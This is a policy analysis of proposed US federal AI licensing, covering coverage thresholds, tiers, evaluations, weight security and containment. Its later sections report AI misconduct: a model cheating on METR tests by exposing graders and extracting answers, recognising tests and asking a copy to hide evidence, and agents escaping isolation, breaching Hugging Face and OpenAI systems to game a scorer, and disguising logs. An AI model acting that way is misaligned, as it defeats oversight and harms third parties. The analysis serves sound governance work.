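ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes two revenue thresholds in the June 2026 draft, $50 million and $500 million. The table lists these alongside the figures in other texts.

| Text | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations | No minimum |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause (2025) | No minimum | Over $1 billion in AI research spending last year, or planned for this year |
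| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue last year; over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | "Very large models" | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | No minimum for the lowest tier; for the next, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; for the highest, $5 billion and $10 billion |

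Revenue is easy to check and gives some idea of whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger. The June draft counts gross revenue from any business, so a carmaker that trained one frontier model would fall into the upper tier. A laboratory that used its models only for its own research might have no revenue. Revenue also tends to come after a model is on sale, but a developer must have the license before training.

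Research spending usually comes before the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause includes planned spending, so it could cover a new company before its first large training run. The FRONTIER Act counts spending over the previous three years, so it would miss that company at first. Its middle-tier threshold is $1 billion over those three years, which is only about $333 million a year. Because the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, a developer just below the threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers.

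A developer's coverage can depend more on whether a text joins its tests with "and" or "or" than on the amounts those tests set. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, uses "or", so it would fully cover a developer of very large models that spends heavily but sells almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act uses "and", which leaves the same developer in its lowest tier.

None of these texts uses company valuation as a criterion. A valuation threshold would cover a laboratory that investors valued highly before it had customers. But a private company's valuation usually comes from occasional funding rounds, and a research unit inside a conglomerate has no valuation of its own. A fall in the stock market could also exempt a developer whose work had not changed.

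Legislators can also combine several triggers. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defined its scope by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending. Adding a trigger gives developers another way to avoid being covered if the rules apply only to those who meet every trigger, but it brings in more developers if meeting one is enough.

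### One set of requirements, or tiers

A licensing law can give every license holder the same duties. That makes the rules simpler to write and follow, because there is only one threshold to defend against gaming and the agency never has to argue with a developer about which class it belongs in. Tiers add thresholds, and each one gives a developer just below it a reason to rearrange its work or accounts to stay there. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulators who suspect such gaming of a compute threshold will start auditing training practices, which takes up everyone's time without making anything safer.

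Supporters of tiered licensing argue that burdens should match risks. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) supports tiered federal licensing, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The two groups wanted the license to cover high-risk uses of narrow AI as well as general-purpose models. A single set of duties for all of these would be either too heavy for a hiring tool or too light for a frontier model.

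Whether a license needs tiers depends largely on which developers it covers. If it applied only to the five to ten largest, they might all reasonably face the same rules. The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no minimum size, and on one reading it could include a small company that adapts somebody else's frontier model, because the compute count includes the original training run. Asking that company to meet the same requirements as OpenAI would make little sense, even setting aside the wider effect of compliance costs on small firms.

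A statute can also create different requirements in practice while using the same wording for every developer. If all developers must provide "adequate" security, an inspector will presumably require more from one with a dangerous model. Disputes over how to classify a developer then take place during the inspection, with less guidance from the statute than explicit tiers would provide.

### Two tiered designs

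The Center for AI Policy worked toward a tiered permit in two steps. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) proposed treating a system as high-risk if it passed any one of several thresholds. The oversight body would adjust these thresholds as algorithms became more efficient, perhaps by using "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for those gains. Making that adjustment requires comparing the performance of models trained with old and new methods, so capability tests would influence the threshold even if the statute mentioned only compute.

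The essay also suggested a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that detect fraud or forecast demand. For other models, the licensing body would examine the developer's technical safeguards, information security and assessments of dangerous capabilities. Developers would supply analyses of how well a model could write malware, design bioweapons, copy itself and deceive people.

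The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) turned these ideas into a proposed statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release*, the bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to regulate systems that posed potential risks. The bill would define several risk levels, which would determine how strictly the agency treated each system, and the riskier systems would need permits. It also provided for hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers. The design depends on accurate classification, because the developer of a dangerous system placed in a low level would never reach the review that would have exposed the mistake.

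Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King took a narrower approach in April 2024. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* addresses biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and would work in three stages.

1. Before training, a developer would notify the oversight body.
2. During development, it would build in safeguards against the four threats and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or an early leak.
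3. Before release, it would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The framework also calls for tiered licensing. Since every model would already have been evaluated, the results would be the natural basis for choosing its tier.

The U.S. Senate bill that followed in December, S. 5616, is simpler. It covers models above a single compute threshold that are available to users in the United States and are either general-purpose or designed for work in a dangerous field such as biology. All of these models face the same evaluation. The framework requires a license, whereas the bill gives an under secretary of commerce the power to prohibit deployment.

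The under secretary would first determine how far a person could get in creating one of the threats without a frontier model. The evaluation would then measure how much the model adds. Developers would run it themselves and submit the results. The under secretary could then open a review, which must finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the model's deployment if its risks were insufficiently mitigated. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

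This removes disputes over tiers but makes a great deal depend on a single decision about each model. It would also let a developer use a model internally indefinitely without triggering the review, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

### A developer that moves up a tier

Alder is a fictional developer in 2030. In this example, Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) have been working for over a year.

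In March, Alder releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years the company has spent $12 billion on AI and earned $4.5 billion in revenue, so it is in the middle tier. It has published a safety framework, undergoes an annual audit, and reports its risk assessments when it releases the model.

In May, an outside researcher connects the model to new software and finds that the model can then break into well-defended company networks without help. Alder's tier doesn't change, because the tiers depend on money. Alder's own framework may require it to reassess the model, and the auditor would eventually check whether it did. If Alder makes a substantial modification in response, it must publish a new report. The commerce secretary could intervene only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, nobody outside Alder has to judge whether its safeguards are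 still adequate.

On September 1, Alder's revenue over the previous 36 months passes $5 billion. This puts it in the highest tier, and it has 90 days, until November 30, to retain an IVO. The bill calls for the revenue calculation on the first day of each month. Alder's accountants can do it, and no official has to make a finding. If Alder ignores the result, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

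The IVO must submit its first report within six months. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, Alder has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on it. The IVO must also file an extra report within seven days of concluding that a later discovery invalidates its findings. This procedure suits the researcher's discovery well, but Alder became subject to it half a year late, and did so because of its sales.

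Suppose Alder instead holds a license with two capability tiers, the higher one for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. In May it must tell the agency what the researcher found. The agency's testers repeat the experiment in June and propose moving the model to the higher tier. Alder objects that the researcher's software carried out most of the attack and that the test network was unrealistic. In August the agency rules against Alder, which must then protect its weights more strongly, restrict access to the model and buy more insurance.

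The danger now triggers the stricter duties, and they take effect sooner. But they depend on a contested test, and Alder operates under the old rules for three months while the agency decides. Congress could shorten that period by imposing the stricter duties as soon as there was credible evidence of danger and hearing the developer's objections afterwards. This would protect the public better, but it would sometimes restrict a harmless model.

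### Assigning tiers without evaluations

The FRONTIER Act and the June draft show that a law can assign tiers from company accounts alone. This works reasonably well for some duties. A company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford an outside assessor, and it probably has enough staff and systems for the assessor to be useful. Spending is a weaker guide to how tightly a developer should guard a particular model, or whether it should let the public use it. An expensive model may fail and be harmless, and a smaller company may build a dangerous one for less money.

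Compute bands can also miss dangerous models. The advocacy group ControlAI accepts this in its proposal, which would prohibit certain dangerous capabilities even in models below its regulatory thresholds. The prohibitions would catch models that the thresholds missed, provided someone tested the smaller models.

Evaluations also matter when the government sets the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. That takes evidence about what models roughly the size of Alder's latest can do, though not a test of that model itself. Without such evidence, the agency risks what researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call "governance misspecification", in which a legal rule relies on a measure that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

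A statute could combine the two methods by placing developers in tiers according to spending, then moving them based on test results. Developers would have a reason to avoid testing if the results could only move them to a stricter tier. The statute could give them a reason to test by starting every large spender in the strictest tier and allowing lighter duties after good results. Developers would then want the tests to find nothing, so the agency would need someone other than the developer to run them.

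## Evaluation results as a licensing criterion

Congress could also require a developer's model to pass an evaluation before the developer gets a license. Altman's 2023 plan for a licensing agency would have worked roughly this way. But evaluations began as research exercises, and turning one into a legal rule requires several decisions.

### Turning a test into a legal rule

Suppose Congress wants to stop the release of any model that can break into well-defended company networks. The statute, or an agency acting under it, would have to do five things:

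1. Choose the capability. "Can carry out cyberattacks" would cover almost any model that writes software, so the rule has to say what kind of network the model breaks into and how much a person may help.
2. Fix the test. Someone has to pick the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether the model's safeguards stay on. With the safeguards on, the test shows what a customer could do with the model. With them off, it comes closer to showing what a thief with the weights could do.
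3. Set a passing line, such as no successful break-in over 30 attempts.
4. Decide who runs the test. The developer knows the model best but wants it to pass. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer's fees, and a government team may lack the staff.
5. Say what follows from failure. The agency could refuse the license, require better safeguards, or only publish the result.

OpenAI's proposed federal framework shows how hard it is to choose which capabilities to test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the framework would have companies evaluate their models for "severe risk" without defining the term, and for progress toward recursive self-improvement, which has no agreed measure. The institute also warns that companies that help write a benchmark help decide what counts as dangerous, even if an agency formally adopts the benchmark.

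If a licensing test is part of a binding regulation, the agency normally has to invite public comment and give reasons before changing it. This protects developers from sudden changes, but the test may become outdated as models advance. Keeping the questions classified would stop developers from training on them, but would also make a bad result harder to contest.

### Drug approval as the model

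In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common strep drug after its laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

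A company first studies a drug's dose and toxicity, then runs several phases of clinical trials on thousands of patients. The FDA oversees the trials from the design stage. Its reviewers then have six to ten months to decide whether the drug may go on sale, and they can investigate the company's results during that time. They base the decision on their judgment of all the evidence rather than on a single passing score.

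*Certified Safe* adapts this kind of approval to AI, but draws more on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs than on the FDA. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need permission to train. It would submit the model's details, a timeline and an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow, and the regulator would verify its security. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would run the experiments after training. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it.

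Agreeing on the requirements beforehand makes it harder for the regulator or the developer to change the standard for passing after seeing the results. But the regulator would write those requirements before anyone knew what the finished model could do. *Certified Safe* identifies writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them as two of the main obstacles to its proposal.

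The comparison between licensing AI models and approving drugs fails in several ways. In a clinical trial, doctors can directly observe a drug's harm to the patients who take it. No agency can let volunteers try to start an epidemic with a chatbot, so testers have to measure related skills, such as answering questions about laboratory methods, and infer the danger from those. Unlike a drug's chemical formula, a model's abilities can keep growing after approval. And a drug mostly endangers the people who take it, while an AI-assisted attack could kill people who have never used the model.

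Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise related objections in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if Congress simply copied it. The product is hard to define, many different parties handle a model between training and use, and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. But they don't rule it out, and they think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

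### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September, would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but would not set a passing score. The Energy Department would have 90 days to create a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

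The department would offer classified tests, including some in which experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers try to get around a model's safeguards. It would then give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. The bill wouldn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, or to wait for the tests to finish before releasing the model. Permission to release a model would therefore depend on whether the developer cooperated, which includes providing the model's weights, rather than on the test results.

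The bill's tests would, in effect, provide evidence for a licensing criterion before Congress chose one. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, drawing on the test results and recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

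The bill's definitions would need to be revised before they could serve as a licensing criterion. The program would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss of control. A model that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" meets the definition of loss of control, so a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in one paragraph might count. A definition this broad may be acceptable in a research program, but almost every model would fail a license test that used it.

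LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has posted a much broader Senate draft that includes an evaluation program under the same section headings.

### OpenAI's proposals and the consequences of a bad result

OpenAI's 2026 proposals keep the tests that Altman described in 2023 but drop the license. The company's June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response.

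The center could not block a release or delay one past its deadline, though the institute suggests allowing it a limited extension. The blueprint includes one firmer measure, a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated models on government systems. But a model would satisfy that rule by undergoing a recognized evaluation, even if its results were poor.

Lehane (2026) gave OpenAI's reasons for federal testing in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argues that states lack the expertise and the access to classified systems that the most technical reviews need. He adds that the government was already testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and that developers needed a more consistent process.

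OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory regulation based on capabilities, and asks governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. That would require a pass/fail threshold, which the post doesn't give. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the requests. But in OpenAI's post, the gate is a step the company introduced for its model Astra before wider use by its own staff. Such a gate can stop a model only if OpenAI chooses to comply.

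Anthropic (2026) attaches more serious consequences to a bad result. Under one option in its framework, an agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The framework also suggests forbidding the agency to act on its own view of the risk. That would protect developers from an overzealous official, but if the developer and its evaluator were both too lenient, the agency could not act on a danger they had missed. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random, which would partly address this problem.

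Anthropic's draft bill appears to set a higher bar. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but rarely that anyone is about to make one, so a court might find that the risk was not imminent.

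### Three results from one evaluation

In June, METR (2026), a research organization that tests frontier models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a set of software tasks. METR expresses such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some tasks, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

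| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under a license that required a time horizon below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if cheating counted as failure, with its whole confidence interval below that limit, but would fail on either of the other estimates. It isn't obvious how a regulator should treat cheating. Stealing the answer doesn't show that a model can do the task, but breaking into a test environment is a skill that would matter to a regulator worried about cyberattacks.

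METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion may well be right, but an agency that adopted it would rely partly on scores the applicant supplied.

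METR also conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing statute would have to let testers report everything they found to the agency.

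Imprecise tests can still be useful when a model is far from being dangerous. In an earlier evaluation, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, but that uncertainty would not matter if a license set the limit at 50 hours. Imprecision becomes a problem as models approach the limit, which is also when the agency most needs an accurate answer.

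### When a model recognizes a test

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only during the test, or perform below its ability on dangerous tasks. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

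METR thought it somewhat reassuring that such behavior was open enough for OpenAI to catch and report. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less of it, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that saw two failures this year and none the next could not tell from the scores whether the model had become safer or better at hiding its failures. METR thinks answering this question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

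Testing at release can also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents.

### Why passing proves less than failing

A failed safety test can justify refusing a license, because a model that has broken into a realistic network during testing has shown that it can. The agency still has to check that the model really has the ability the test appears to show. If it had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, it might have refused a license because the model seemed able to do weeks of skilled work, when the model had only found the answers.

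Passing is weaker evidence even if the model does its best. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that testers see no success in 30 attempts is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, so the model would probably pass the test described at the start of this section. An attacker who made 100 attempts after release would have about an 87 percent chance of getting in at least once. Testers would need roughly 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. More attempts would not help if the testers wrote poor instructions, lacked software that an attacker would have, or chose the wrong tasks.

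A statute could let a confirmed failure on an evaluation block the license, while treating a pass as only one part of the developer's case. The agency could then refuse a license for a model that had passed if, for example, the testers had too little time or the developer had withheld the version without safeguards.

### Imperfect tests in other fields

Supporters of licensing can reply that every regulator relies on imperfect tests. For 24 years the FDA cleared new drugs under a law that did not require trials of effectiveness. Even that weaker law gave the agency authority to refuse a drug when the evidence was inadequate. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, used it to reject the application for thalidomide, which spared the United States most of the birth defects seen abroad. An AI agency with similar authority could refuse licenses when the evidence was inadequate, without waiting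 for evaluation science to mature.

*Certified Safe* notes that the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration also put considerable effort into monitoring products after approving them. If a test misses a danger, the regulator may still find it once the product is in use and act before the harm spreads. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous strep drug.

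The reply works fairly well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the agency could order the developer to switch it off. It is much less convincing for a model whose weights are public or stolen, because the agency could not recover all the copies. Even when the model can be switched off, the agency could safely rely on a pass only if someone kept testing the model after release, so keeping the license would still depend on evaluations.

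## Information security and protection of model weights

Most license conditions depend on the developer controlling its model, and it loses that control once somebody steals the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account, but a thief with a copy can train away the refusals and run the model where nobody is watching. The agency could revoke the developer's license, but the thief would still have the model. Insurance might pay for some of the damage but would not prevent it.

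Running a stolen model costs far less than building one. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for running a model on a thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Protecting the weights doesn't prevent every kind of copying. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models and training their own models on the answers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This technique, called distillation, copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Research methods can also leak, and a brief conversation can be enough to reveal some of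 them, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Weights are easier to guard because they are very large files that few people need to copy.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The study estimates how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker and defines a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

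| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider threat program, simulated attacks by an elite outside team |
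| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data can help protect model weights even after an attacker gets in. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the hardware allows only one megabyte a second to leave, the theft takes about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this control extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

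The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some believed that the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require government help. It also cautioned that its lists of controls are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so an agency could start from them but would have to write its own rules.

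### Where developers stand

Developers don't publish their RAND security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI. Their safety policies mostly describe what they plan to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security among the shared components.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its own ASL-3 standard (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, this standard was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, but not against state programs that target the company specifically. That puts its stated aim around SL3.

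Outside estimates are similar but rest on little public evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model without permission is less serious than taking its weights, but the breach suggests that contractors were a weak point. The FAR.AI speaker says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A company that allows this fails to meet one of the SL2 controls.

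In July, seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index has no separate grade for weight security, and its reviewers relied on public material and company surveys. An agency would have to inspect a developer directly to learn its actual level of weight security.

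### Nuclear plants and defense contractors

The federal government already requires some private companies to defend themselves against serious attackers. The operator of a nuclear power plant must protect it against a "design basis threat", the attack that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells operators to plan for. The commission's regulations describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have an insider's help, a vehicle bomb or the means to attack the plant's computers. The commission keeps a more detailed description of the threat secret.

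Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission check a power plant's barriers, alarms, guard training and staff vetting. At least once every three years they also watch a mock assault, in which a trained team tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its reactor security rules, so some of these requirements may change.

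Under a separate regulation, a nuclear plant's design need not protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The attackers at SL5 are also foreign governments. If Congress followed the nuclear precedent, it might require AI developers to reach SL3 or SL4 and give federal agencies part of the responsibility for SL5. An army can defend a power plant from outside, but a government agency would need access to a developer's network to do much against a spy on it.

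Defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information follow a different system, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The Defense Department began adding it to contracts in stages in November 2025. At the second of its three levels, a contractor must meet 110 requirements from a federal standard, such as limiting who can use a system and keeping audit logs. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor every three years. Assessors read documents, interview staff and test the controls. At the third level, government assessors check 24 more requirements, including a penetration test at least once a year, in which testers try to break in.

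Nuclear inspectors check whether a plant's defenses can stop a particular attack, while defense assessors check whether a contractor has a set of controls. A list of controls is easier to inspect and makes the company's obligations clearer, but a company can have every control on the list and still have a weakness that none of them covers. The contractor certification also requires less than RAND's SL3, which lists the certification's top level as only one of many items.

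### Writing the license condition

A license condition could use both methods. The agency would first define which attackers a developer's security should stop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has each company that signs it make that choice. A licensing agency should probably make it instead, because a developer can save money by planning for a weaker attacker.

The agency would then set minimum controls, perhaps starting from one of RAND's lists, and let a developer use a different control if it could show that it worked as well. The agency should not accept weak security in one area because a developer is strong in another. RAND warns that extra spending against hackers does nothing to stop a thief who bribes an employee.

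Inspectors would need to see more than a written policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders should verify developers' security claims, using secure access to unpublished information. For example, an inspector could search for stray copies of the weights and count the people who can access them. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

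A hired team would also try to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 list calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. The agency could judge the developer on whether the team reached the weights, how long it went unnoticed and how quickly the developer fixed the problem. Finding a flaw should not by itself mean failure, because a good team will nearly always find one. As with dangerous capability evaluations, a failure would be stronger evidence than a pass, since a foreign intelligence service may have methods the hired team lacks.

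Vetting staff is harder for a private company than for the government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft written with security staff from several developers, proposes five levels of vetting, the higher of which include interviews with the employee and with references. It would also require two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. The draft describes these measures as the closest that companies can get to a government security clearance, and leaves open whether they would be enough against the most capable states. A licensing statute could give developers access to government background checks. Federal law already does this for nuclear plants, whose operators must send employees' fingerprints to the FBI.

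Finally, the developer would have to report breaches. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report weight theft and to cover weight security in the safety frameworks that auditors would check. But a developer can report only the breaches it discovers, and RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undetected for years. The condition should therefore also require developers to keep detailed logs and search them regularly for signs of theft.

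### Keeping a model contained

Weight protection stops people from taking a model, while containment stops the model from acting outside the systems where its developer wants it to work. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a network with no outside connections, which obstructs both a spy and a model. But a spy first has to get in, whereas the developer gives the model computers, software tools and sometimes practice targets to attack. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but the first version of their standard contains no measures specific to it.

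In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training runs, the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) did not have permission to contact each other or the internet. Some found ways to do both, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those signs were. They fixed the flaws they had found, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

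On July 8, agents in those evaluations began exchanging messages again. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they took control of servers and obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems.

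METR thinks the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not solve. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform.

From July 13, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19, and the next day it connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had already disclosed. OpenAI's account does not mention any theft of model weights. But SL3 protections must account for attackers who may be insiders or know of secret software flaws, so the incident is evidence that this part of OpenAI's research network fell short of SL3.

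METR's investigation was fairly limited. Two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The evidence on those matters comes mainly from OpenAI. Even so, the company's technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

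### What a license before release would have missed

A license that OpenAI needed only before releasing a model would have done little to prevent this attack. An internal research model carried out most of it, and OpenAI had no plan to release that model, so the company would not have applied for a license.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A pre-release review of that model might not have exposed the danger, because the agency would presumably have tested it with the safeguards customers get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation, so reviewers might have seen a much safer system than the one OpenAI was running internally.

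A company license with a containment condition could have done more. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these evaluations. An inspector could have found that gap by comparing a list of all evaluations with a list of the monitored ones, without judging any model. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company has studied the incident and now knows what to look for.

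The condition could also have required OpenAI to report the unauthorized internet access its team saw in late May. The agency would then have had about six weeks to respond before the agents in the July evaluations began communicating. Checking the isolation might not have helped, because OpenAI had already tested it and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

OpenAI has adopted rules that an agency could turn into license conditions. It now monitors all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check past alerts to see whether staff met that deadline.

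The inspector would also need trustworthy records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A license could require developers to store logs where the model cannot change them, and RAND's SL4 list already includes hardware protection for monitoring logs.

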